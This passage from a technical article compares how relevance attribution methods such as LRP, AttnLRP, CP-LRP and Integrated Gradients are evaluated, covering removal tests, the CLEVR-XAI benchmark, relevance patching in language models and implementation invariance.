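This avoids a second pass through the graph. The detach approach doesn't have the problem because it passes derivatives through an addition and multiplies by the activations only at the end.

Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92% of the 31,465 nodes in the graphs of 15 architectures, including the speech recognition model Whisper and Mamba, a language model without attention. This is good evidence that rules for a short list of operations are enough for very different networks, and having these rules removes most of the work of supporting a new network.

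However, coverage shows only that a rule exists for a node, not that the rule is a good one. For addition, the paper gives an example rule that splits relevance by absolute size:

R_a = |a| / (|a| + |b|) · R_{a+b}

Bach and colleagues rejected this split for linear classifiers. In a transformer, every residual connection is an addition. If an attention layer subtracts 3 from an activation of 5, this rule gives the layer positive relevance even though it lowered the result to 2. LRP-0 and the detach approach give the layer a relevance of −3.

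## Do the scores match what happens when inputs or components are changed?

AttnLRP and CP-LRP can give different scores for the same prediction, and so can the rules for image networks. For most networks, nobody knows the correct explanation, so it can't be used to choose between the scores. People can outline the horse in a photograph, but they can't tell in advance whether the network used the horse or a copyright tag. A strange heatmap may therefore come from an error in the method or accurately show an error in the network. Ancona and colleagues warn against judging heatmaps by eye, because people tend to favour explanations that match their expectations, even if another explanation reflects the network better.

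Even knowing a system's equations only partly helps to check the scores, because a network that predicts the Lorenz-63 system well can still respond to its inputs differently than the system does.

### What researchers measure instead

Most tests either change an input or component and check whether the scores predicted the effect, or compare the heatmap with a region that ought to matter. The first four rows of this table list tests for images, which Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) discuss in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. The last row comes from research on language models.

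| Test | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or blur parts of the input | How far the output moves | The altered input may look like nothing in the training data |
| Remove the top-scoring pixels from the training images and retrain | How much accuracy the new network loses | The result concerns a different network |
| Randomize the weights | Whether the heatmap reacts to the network at all | It says little about the heatmap of the trained network |
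| Compare with a labelled object | How much relevance lies on the object | The network may have used the background |
| Swap an internal activation | How much one component affects the output | It needs a suitable second input and many forward passes |

Checking scores against labelled objects has another problem. Photographers tend to put the main object in the middle of the image, so even a method that always points to the centre often hits it.

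### Removing several features at once

Even within the first row of the table, the result depends on how much is removed. Ancona and colleagues tested a sigmoid network that recognises a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, while leave-one-out did not. When they set pixels to zero in order of their scores, the leave-one-out ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that many pixels in the middle carry the same information, so removing a group of them affects the output much more than removing one.

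They turned this observation into a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

Σ_{i in S} R_i = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero)

Leave-one-out satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. If N is the total number of features, Sensitivity-N is completeness with a zero baseline. LRP-ε has this property if ε is negligible, the network has no biases, and its activation function σ satisfies σ(0) = 0.

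Ancona and colleagues' proof that only a linear model satisfies the requirements for every n uses the same conflict between subsets as the earlier example of a function that needs both features. Sensitivity-1 sets every score equal to the leave-one-out score. According to the proof, a nonlinear model must contain a pair of features for which these scores fail Sensitivity-2.

Removing only one or two features at a time can miss a mismatch between the scores and the output. For min(1, x_1 + x_2 + x_3) at (1, 1, 1), removing any one or two features leaves the output at 1, so scores of zero match those removals. They fail only when all three features are removed and the output drops to 0. A nonlinear function does not always cause a mismatch. For x_1² + x_2², leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients both score each feature as its own square, which matches every removal, while Gradient × Input gives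 twice that amount and fails. No set of scores can match every removal when features interact, and some methods also fail on curved functions without interactions.

### What the correlations showed

No method can pass completely on a real network, and there are too many possible subsets to check them all, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came. For each input, they drew 100 random subsets of each size n, from one feature to about 80% of the features. They computed the Pearson correlation between the summed scores of each subset and the change in the output when they set those features to zero, then averaged the correlation over 1,000 inputs.

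This measurement is less strict than the definition. Suppose three features act independently and contribute 3, 1 and −2. If a method scores them 5, 3 and 0, each score is 2 too high. The total for every subset of size n is then 2n too high, so the correlation across subsets of that size is still 1. Doubling all the scores would not lower it either. The test therefore can't detect relevance that ε removes from all features in the same proportion.

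LRP-ε failed the test with sigmoid and softplus activations, where the ratio σ(z)/z is not an average gradient. Poor accuracy does not explain the failure, since the sigmoid and softplus networks classified between 98.1% and 98.8% of the MNIST test digits correctly, about as many as the ReLU networks.

Leave-one-out had the highest correlation for small subsets, but this fell steadily as the subset size n grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing how larger groups of features act together. On the simpler networks, the correlations came close to 1 for at least some n. Ancona and colleagues take this as evidence that methods can report negative contributions correctly, but the example with scores of 5, 3 and 0 shows that a high correlation doesn't guarantee that they do. They give better evidence by showing that removing the lowest-scoring pixels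 of the digit zero raised the output.

All the gradient-based methods predicted signs poorly on Inception V3, a much deeper image network, although the network classified 95.9% of the test images correctly. This fits the noisy heatmaps that led practitioners to use other rules in convolutional layers. The test is also harsh, because setting randomly chosen pixels to zero covers a photograph with grey specks that were absent from the training images. LRP-ε was the only LRP rule Ancona and colleagues tested, so their result doesn't apply to composites.

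### A benchmark with known objects

CLEVR-XAI tests relevance scores without altering images, using questions whose answers depend on particular objects. It builds on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with coloured balls, cubes and cylinders on a plain grey surface. For a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the relevance should lie mainly on that sphere. Arras, Osman and Samek generated 10,000 images with three to ten objects each, along with 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex questions that can involve several.

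They explained a Relation Network, which reads the image with convolutional layers and compares pairs of image positions in the light of the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They used two measures:

- Mass accuracy is the relevance on the target object divided by the relevance in the whole image.
- Rank accuracy takes as many top-scoring pixels as the object has, and counts the fraction that lie on it.

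The target covered 428 of the 16,384 pixels on average, so a uniform heatmap would have a mass accuracy of only about 0.03. These are the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, z+ in hidden layers and zB in the first layer | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| LRP, z+ in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
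| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

(Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer and enlarges it to the size of the image.)

The epsilon rule did worse the more layers it covered. Using LRP-ε in only the last three layers matched the best setting or did slightly worse. Using it in all fully connected layers was consistently worse. Arras and colleagues report that it "performed very poorly" when used in every layer, but they give no number. Since the image passes only through ReLUs and ε was 0.001, the scores from using it in every layer should have been close to those of Gradient × Input, whose best variant reached 0.43.

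These numbers somewhat overstate every method's performance, because the researchers chose each method's settings on the same questions they used to report results. The settings mattered a lot. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with a black image. The researchers also tried ten ways to merge the three colour channels into one positive score per pixel. Because the merged scores are all positive, they can't show whether a method got negative contributions right, so the test doesn't penalise the z+ rule for ignoring them.

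The benchmark still relies on the assumption that the network uses the object in question. Questions about colour are a good check because only the object itself shows its colour. LRP's mass accuracy on them was 0.87, almost the same as on all simple questions. For questions about shape, the network might also use shadows, which the masks leave out. The researchers excluded wrong answers because the network may have used a different object. In one example, the network answered "brown" when asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, and the heatmaps highlighted a brown cylinder nearby. Every method scored zero on the ball, although the heatmaps probably explained the mistake correctly.

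Object size also had a large effect on the scores. On targets of more than 1,000 pixels, the score for Gradient × Input rose from 0.43 to 0.77 and the score for the best LRP setting rose from 0.85 to 0.91, so much of LRP's advantage in this benchmark comes from small or partly hidden objects.

### Why the benchmark contradicts other tests

Guided Backpropagation did well on CLEVR-XAI but failed the randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues, while Grad-CAM passed that test but did badly on CLEVR-XAI. In a test that removed pixels and retrained the network, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than random scores. Arras and colleagues criticize these tests for departing too far from the original network and prediction. That criticism is fair if the goal is to explain a particular prediction, but the heatmaps may still be insensitive to some things they should reflect.

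The z+ rule can succeed on the CLEVR-XAI benchmark even though Sixt and colleagues proved that its heatmaps depend less and less on the later layers. Arras and colleagues say they could not confirm this problem in their 12-layer network, but they asked different questions about an image and always explained the answer the network gave. A new question changes the activations in the fully connected layers, and the z+ rule passes relevance to the active neurons, so the heatmap can move to another object even if the rule is insensitive to the class. Sixt and colleagues kept the activations the same and explained a different class. The equivalent test on CLEVR-XAI would be to ask one question and compare the heatmaps for "metal" and "rubber". The benchmark therefore supports using the z+ rule to locate the object a network used, but not to explain why it preferred one answer to another.

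### From images to language models

By 2025, researchers were mainly interested in transformers, which needed new rules and new tests. Each new method had done best in the tests reported in the paper that introduced it. Ali and colleagues' CP-LRP beat attention-based methods and Gradient × Input. Achtibat and colleagues then tested AttnLRP by removing and inserting inputs, and it did better than CP-LRP and several attention- and gradient-based methods. A third method, ALTI-Logit, had also beaten the methods it was tested against, but nobody had compared it with LRP.

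Arras and colleagues (2025) set out to make this comparison on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, using subject–verb agreement in natural text. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb agrees with "keys", not "cabinet". They explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms and measured how much of the positive relevance fell on the subject.

The subject of the sentence in this task plays roughly the same role as the target object in CLEVR-XAI. The task has the same weakness, because a model may infer whether the subject is singular or plural from other words, such as "these" or "several", and a method that correctly highlights those words then scores lower.

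ALTI-Logit differs from LRP mainly in how it treats MLPs. Both hold the attention weights and the scale in the normalization layers constant, but ALTI-Logit does not trace the relevance of MLP outputs back to the input, so its input token scores add up to the logit only when the MLP output scores are included. AttnLRP traces relevance furthest, through the MLPs and also into the queries and keys. A comparison on input tokens alone can therefore penalise ALTI-Logit for relevance that it assigns to MLP outputs by design.

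### When two removal tests disagree

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares AttnLRP and CP-LRP with two kinds of removal on two BERT models, one trained on short film-review sentences (SST) and the other on full reviews (IMDB). A token's leave-one-out score is the change in the predicted logit when only that token is masked.

They also removed tokens cumulatively. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first and stay high when the least relevant are removed first. The difference between the two curves is a common measure of the scores' quality, and a larger difference is better.

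| Data | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST | Leave-one-out | 1 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | Leave-one-out | 1 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

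On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP did slightly better when tokens were removed cumulatively. You et al. describe this as the general pattern, but their IMDB results don't support it. On IMDB, CP-LRP did better on the cumulative test, and the two methods' correlations with leave-one-out were nearly equal.

The leave-one-out rows explain how a method can win one test and lose the other. Leave-one-out agrees perfectly with itself, but both LRP variants beat it on the cumulative test, by a wide margin on IMDB. A small function shows why this can happen:

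f(x) = min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.3 x_3

At (1, 1, 1), the output is 1.3. Either x_1 or x_2 alone is enough for the first term, so both have a leave-one-out score of 0. The leave-one-out score of x_3 is 0.3. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The next table shows the results of removing the features in order from the highest score to the lowest.

| Scores used for the order | After one removal | After two | After three | Average |
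|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 0, 0, 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients: 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.53 |

Integrated Gradients does best on the cumulative test because its order removes the redundant pair first, yet its correlation with leave-one-out is −1, the worst possible value. Film reviews often contain this kind of redundancy. If a reviewer calls a film "dull" and "tedious", the model can still classify the review as negative when only one of those words is removed.

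The cumulative test also uses only the order of the scores, whereas the correlation depends on their relative sizes. Leave-one-out is the right comparison for measuring the effect of a single word given all the others, while cumulative removal is better for finding the group of words that supported the prediction.

### Does the softmax rule cause the disagreement?

You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's low correlation with leave-one-out to its softmax rule. The rule uses the local slope of the softmax, which can be a poor guide to the effect of a change as large as removing a token. They also argue that some of the relevance reflects the softmax's default of even attention rather than the input.

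You and colleagues applied CP-LRP's treatment of attention to some of BERT's 12 layers and AttnLRP's to the rest to find out where the difference matters. On SST, using CP-LRP in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for CP-LRP throughout. Using it in layers 1 to 6 raised the correlation only to 0.29. They conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this for the middle layers at most, since using CP-LRP in the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but using it in layers 10 to 12 lowered it to 0.21.

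The experiment can't show whether the softmax rule caused the improvement, because CP-LRP also skips the equal split between attention weights and values. Rescaling each set of scores to sum to 1 may also have affected the results, because it reverses all the signs when the original sum is negative.

AttnLRP led CP-LRP only slightly in the cumulative test on SST, 0.83 to 0.79, and a mixed setting with CP-LRP in layers 3 to 12 scored 0.95, better than either method alone. Since the scores are this sensitive to the method used in a couple of layers, it would be unwise to choose a method based on that test. The correlation on SST is stronger evidence, though it comes from one model on one data set, and inputs with a masked token are unusual for BERT.

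### Swapping internal activations

Researchers who study how language models work are often more interested in components, such as a particular attention layer or MLP, than in input tokens. Activation patching tests a component directly by running the model on one prompt, replacing the component's activation with its value from another prompt, and recording the change in the output. However, it requires a separate forward pass for each component.

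Attribution patching is a fast approximation. For a component with activation a and an output measure L, it estimates the effect of the swap as

(a_patch − a_original) · ∂L/∂a

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the output metric. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. Relevance patching (RelP), by Jafari and colleagues, keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with LRP's modified derivative.

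Jafari and colleagues tested both approximations on indirect object identification. After "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Tom". The second prompt swaps the two names, and the output measure is the difference between their logits. They made 100 such prompt pairs from three templates and ran them through eight models. The table gives the correlation of each approximation with activation patching. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output.

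| Model | MLP: gradient | MLP: RelP | Attention: gradient | Attention: RelP | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
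| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP improved the correlation for the residual stream and for MLP outputs in every model. The largest gain was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs, the gain was mostly small because the gradient was already accurate, and RelP was slightly worse on GPT-2 Small. RelP also did better than the gradient on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, but its correlations there were only between 0.55 and 0.62, so it may be less accurate on larger models.

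The GPT-2 and Pythia results are unusually informative about LRP because RelP changed so little of ordinary backpropagation in those models. Linear layers used LRP-0, which leaves backpropagation unchanged, and attention had no special rule. The whole improvement must therefore come from holding the LayerNorm scale constant and using average gradients for the activation functions. Jafari and colleagues don't separate the effects of these two changes. They cite Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, for the view that LayerNorm causes much of the trouble in the residual stream.

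Nanda also found that gradients are unreliable at the first MLP of GPT-2 Small, which acts like an extension of the token embeddings. This may help explain correlations near zero. Pearson's correlation gives great weight to extreme values, so a few badly wrong estimates can greatly lower it even if the rest are reasonable.

The GELU example, a swap from −1 to −3, showed that an average gradient taken from zero can give a change the wrong sign. The high correlations suggest that such errors are rare or small on this task, at least in the smaller models. They don't show that the same holds for other behaviour, because this task has advantages that free-form text lacks. All the prompts have nearly the same wording, the answer is a single token, and there is an obvious second prompt to swap with.

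### From components to circuits

Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to look for circuits, small sets of components that produce a behaviour together. They worked with Pythia-70M on subject–verb agreement, and split its activations into features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe an activation by a few active features out of many. They kept the features that scored above a threshold and replaced all the others with their average activations. If m is the model's performance on the task, the circuit's faithfulness is

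(m of the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

A value of 1 means the circuit alone performs like the whole model. The researchers found the circuits using 300 examples and tested them on 100 others. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 individual neurons to account for half.

RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients with ten steps, and more faithful when the circuits consisted of neurons. RelP also took less computation, because it needed only one backward pass. Testing a circuit's faithfulness is more demanding than measuring a correlation, because the selected components have to work together. But the test replaces everything outside the circuit with average values at once, which can put the model in a state that no real text produces.

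### A 2026 relative of AttnLRP

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) propose a method that scores both tokens and internal components without a second prompt. It takes the direction that raises the target token's logit and propagates it backward through the model. It freezes the normalization scale and uses the ratio of output to pre-activation for MLP gates, as LRP does. Its softmax rule comes from AttnLRP.

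The main difference is that the user can choose how much weight each path gets. In attention, the weights for queries, keys and values add up to 1. Giving all the weight to the values corresponds to CP-LRP, while giving 1/4 to the queries, 1/4 to the keys and 1/2 to the values corresponds to AttnLRP. The BERT results suggest that neither split is best for every model, so choosing the weights by experiment is a sensible next step.

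Jantsch and colleagues tested the token scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three data sets that contain facts to complete, questions about a passage, and film reviews. They either replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros or kept only those tokens, and measured the probability of the correct next token. Their total score is the probability with only the top tokens kept minus the probability with those tokens zeroed.

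| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Best attention-based method | 19.57 | 72.40 | 11.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Gradient × Input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

The new method had the highest total on all three data sets, though on questions about a passage it was only slightly ahead of averaging the attention weights. Its lead came mostly from the test in which the model kept the top-ranked tokens. When those tokens were removed instead, an attention-based ranking reduced the probability more than the new method did on two of the three data sets. Gradient × Input was hardly better than chance on two of the data sets, which is consistent with its poor results in other deep networks.

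The token comparison includes neither AttnLRP nor CP-LRP. The method shares many parts with both, so the gap to Gradient × Input may come from the frozen normalization and the ratio at the gates, as it did for RelP, rather than from the adjustable weights. Running the same test with the weights set to the CP-LRP and AttnLRP values would settle this.

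## Can two networks that compute the same function get different scores?

An attribution method can be tested without knowing the correct explanation, by checking whether it gives the same scores for two networks that produce the same output for every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this requirement implementation invariance. They argue that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the input features, regardless of how the network computes that output. Their practical concern is that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function with different weights. The random starting point of training may determine which weights it ends up with, and that shouldn't change the heatmap.

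Gradient × Input gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function, because a derivative depends only on the function. So do Integrated Gradients, which averages derivatives, and leave-one-out, which only compares outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues used two small networks that compute the same function to show that LRP can give them different scores.

### Two networks that differ in one bias

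The networks are

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

g(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

In f, the output neuron has a bias of −1. In g, the first hidden neuron has it instead. If x_1 is at least 1, then ReLU(x_1) − 1 equals ReLU(x_1 − 1), so the outputs are equal. If x_1 is below 1, both outputs are 0. At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues report these scores for x_1 and x_2:

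| Method | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

The LRP row is correct only if the denominator leaves out the biases. In f, the hidden neurons then contribute 3 and −1 to a denominator of 2, which divides the relevance of 1 into 1.5 and −0.5. In g, they contribute 2 and −1 to a denominator of 1, so they receive relevances of 2 and −1. Each hidden neuron has only one input, so it passes all its relevance to that input.

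This convention comes from *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016), which Sundararajan and colleagues cite for LRP. The paper includes a bias in the forward pass, but its epsilon rule divides by the sum of the weighted inputs without the bias.

The difference disappears when the denominator includes the biases. In f, the output neuron's denominator is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so x_1 gets 3, x_2 gets −1 and the bias keeps −1. In g, the first hidden neuron gets a relevance of 2 and has a pre-activation of 3 − 1 = 2, so it passes 3 to x_1 and its bias keeps −1.

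| Treatment of the bias | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the denominator | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Share split evenly between the neuron's inputs | 2.5 and −1.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Bias keeps its share | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

The scores in the last row agree because this version of LRP-ε equals Gradient × Input, which depends only on the function. Ancona and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks when ε is negligible, with each bias included once in the denominator. (Their printed formula puts the bias inside the sum over inputs. Read literally, it would count the bias of f twice and give a denominator of zero.) The scores may still depend on more than the function at inputs where a ReLU receives exactly zero, because the derivative may not exist there.

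The invariant scores of 3 and −1 sum to 2, although the output is 1. The two treatments that make the heatmap add up to the output fail the invariance test.

### When the objection applies to LRP-ε

The counterexample therefore doesn't affect LRP-ε if the network uses ReLUs, the denominators include the biases, and ε is negligible. If any of these conditions fails, two equivalent networks can get different scores.

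With ε = 0.5 and biases included, x_1 gets 1.71 in f and 1.60 in g. Rescaling a neuron can have a larger effect. If a ReLU neuron has no bias, we can multiply its incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the function the network computes. But a pre-activation of 0.5 becomes 5, and the share of relevance the neuron passes on rises from 50% to 91%. Setting ε to a fraction of the layer's typical pre-activation avoids this problem if every neuron in the layer is rescaled by the same factor.

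Other activation functions can cause a failure even when ε is zero. Hard tanh clips its input to between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs can do the same:

hardtanh(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

At x = 3, both sides equal 1. A network with a single hard tanh neuron passes the whole relevance of 1 to x. In the ReLU version, the hidden neurons have relevances of 4 and −2. Each neuron's bias receives a relevance of 1, so x receives 3 and −3, for a total of 0. The hard tanh score is more useful here, because raising x from 0 to 3 raises the output from 0 to 1. A method can pass the invariance test and still give a poor score, as Gradient × Input does by giving x a score of 0 in both versions.

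Rules that favour positive contributions have a more serious problem. The z+ rule gives scores of 1 and 0 for both f and g, but an appendix to *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) shows it failing on VGG19, an image network. The researchers arranged several images in a grid and connected each classification head to only one cell, so the other cells could not affect its output. They then inserted a linear layer with two more neurons than the layer above it, without changing the function. After this change, the z+ rule assigned nearly all the relevance to the disconnected cells.

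Adding two neurons to a network can change its scores without changing the function it computes. Suppose the output is x_1, and we add two neurons that both compute 100x_2, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. They cancel, so the output is still x_1. When x_1 = x_2 = 1, the z+ rule ignores the negative contribution and gives x_2 about 99% of the relevance, although x_2 has no effect on the output. LRP-ε includes both contributions and gives x_2 a score of 0.

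### The order of multiplication

The equal-split rule for products, which AttnLRP uses in attention layers, gives different scores depending on how a program groups the factors. You et al. show this for x_1x_2x_3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the program computes (x_1x_2)x_3, the rule assigns 12 to x_3 and 12 to x_1x_2, then divides the second 12 equally, so x_1 and x_2 get 6 each. If the program computes x_1(x_2x_3), x_1 gets 12, and x_2 and x_3 get 6 each.

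| Method | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x_1x_2)x_3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, x_1(x_2x_3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out or Gradient × Input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley value, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The Shapley value justifies an equal split for two factors, but applying that split twice does not give the Shapley value for three. A rule that treated the whole product as one operation and gave each factor a third of the relevance would not depend on the grouping.

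You and colleagues then tested the effect in a trained network. They used a form of attention without a softmax, in which the output is the product of the matrices Q (queries), Kᵀ (transposed keys) and V (values). Since (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV), they built one network for each order of multiplication and gave both the same weights. The networks classified MNIST digits, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy. The table gives the correlations between the pixel scores.

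| Method | Between the two networks | With leave-one-out, in each network |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 and −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

With a correlation of 0.79, the heatmaps are similar but clearly not the same, even though the only change is one a programmer might make for speed. The negative correlation for Integrated Gradients again shows that invariance alone doesn't make scores match the effect of removing features.

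It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary transformers. A standard attention layer applies a softmax between the two multiplications, so a program can't change their order. You et al. suspect that standard attention has similar problems, but their experiment tests neither this nor LRP-ε for linear layers. They call the product rule an ε-rule, but the failure comes from the equal split and would remain with ε = 0.

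### Batch normalization and standard forms

Batch normalization, a common technique for speeding up training, causes a version of this problem in many image networks. In a trained network, it subtracts a stored mean from each activation, divides by a stored standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. All these numbers are fixed, so one can merge the operation into a neighbouring linear layer by adjusting that layer's weights and biases, without changing the network's outputs.

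Suppose the normalization receives activations of 3 and 1, subtracts 2 from the first and leaves the second unchanged. The next neuron adds the results and outputs 2. After merging, the neuron adds 3 and 1 directly and has a bias of −2. If the neuron's relevance is 2, the two activations receive:

| Treatment of the bias | Separate layers | Merged layer |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the denominator | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
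| Bias keeps its share | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |

Merging therefore does not change the LRP-0 scores when biases are included. The same is true of any neighbouring linear layers unless a sum between them is exactly zero, because LRP-0 otherwise multiplies by their weights just as backpropagation does.

For other rules, the difference can be large. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a linear neuron, and the normalization multiplies the sum by −1 and adds 5. If relevance passes through the normalization unchanged, the z+ rule gives all of it to the first input. Merging the normalization into the linear layer reverses the signs of the weights, so the contributions become −3 and 1. If the z+ rule leaves out the bias, it now gives all the relevance to the second input.

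Practitioners usually merge the layers before they apply LRP. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to do this whether the normalization comes before or after the activation function. Rewriting a network into a standard form in this way is called canonization, and Zennit provides canonizers to do it.

Canonization gives the same scores to networks that differ only in ways the tool can recognise. It doesn't help with f and g, because they have no neighbouring linear layers to merge and neither is obviously the standard form. You et al. suggest treating larger blocks of attention as single units, but leave the details to future work. Canonization also takes effort, and Lee and Millan Arias complain that users of module-based tools have to learn how to merge, split and modify parts of each new architecture correctly.

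Their alternative, DynamicLRP, avoids this work by applying rules to basic operations, but the scores can then depend on how the code breaks a function into operations. Under the absolute-value rule they give as an example, even the order of addition matters. Suppose a program adds 5, −5 and 1, and the sum has a relevance of 1. If the program adds 5 and −5 first, those two terms get no relevance and the 1 gets all of it. If it adds −5 and 1 first, the scores for 5, −5 and 1 are 0.56, 0.37 and 0.07. Gradient × Input gives scores of 5, −5 and 1 in either order.

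### Should an explanation describe the function or the computation?

These examples count against LRP only if an explanation should depend on the function alone. Sundararajan and colleagues say it should, as does *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), which warns that scores could otherwise carry information about the architecture.

The opposing view is that a heatmap should describe how this particular network reached its output. A direct defence of this view is harder to find, but some LRP research relies on it. Lee and Millan Arias credit LRP's "tight rooting in the model architecture" with helping it avoid weaknesses of gradient and perturbation methods. Arras and colleagues, in their work on CLEVR-XAI, want heatmaps to reflect how the network internally processes the image and the question. They also argue that an image classifier's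 heatmaps for different classes can reasonably look alike, because the network detects features in much the same way for every class until its last layer.

The function view implies that input scores can't distinguish between two mechanisms with the same outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their method doesn't address "the logic employed by the network". The view is also of little use to researchers who look for circuits, since a network's function alone doesn't determine which neurons or attention heads it has.

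Implementation invariance doesn't settle which method to use, either. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Friedman about four requirements:

- implementation invariance
- completeness
- a score of zero for any feature that the function doesn't depend on
- linearity, which means that the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their scores

Only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, always satisfy all four requirements. Integrated Gradients is the path method that uses a straight line. The forum post *Interpretability* points out that people disagree about which requirements are common sense, and that the most widely accepted ones allow every path method.

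The requirement also applies only to networks that agree on every possible input. Two classifiers could agree on all real photographs and still get different Integrated Gradients scores, because the path from a black image to the photograph passes through dimmed pictures on which they may disagree.

Someone who holds the computation view has to say which details of the computation matter. Few people would say that a network reaches its output in a meaningfully different way after a programmer merges its batch normalization or changes the order of a matrix product, but either change can alter the scores. Canonization fits poorly with this view because it changes the computation before explaining it. One can defend canonization by saying that some details of the computation don't matter, but this concedes part of the function view.

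The function view seems stronger for heatmaps of input features. A reader who sees scores of 2 and −1 for one network and 1.5 and −0.5 for another can't tell from these numbers that a bias is in a different place, so the difference doesn't help the reader understand the computation. The computation view is more convincing for scores of internal components, where the researcher is asking about a particular mechanism and can test the answer by changing that component.
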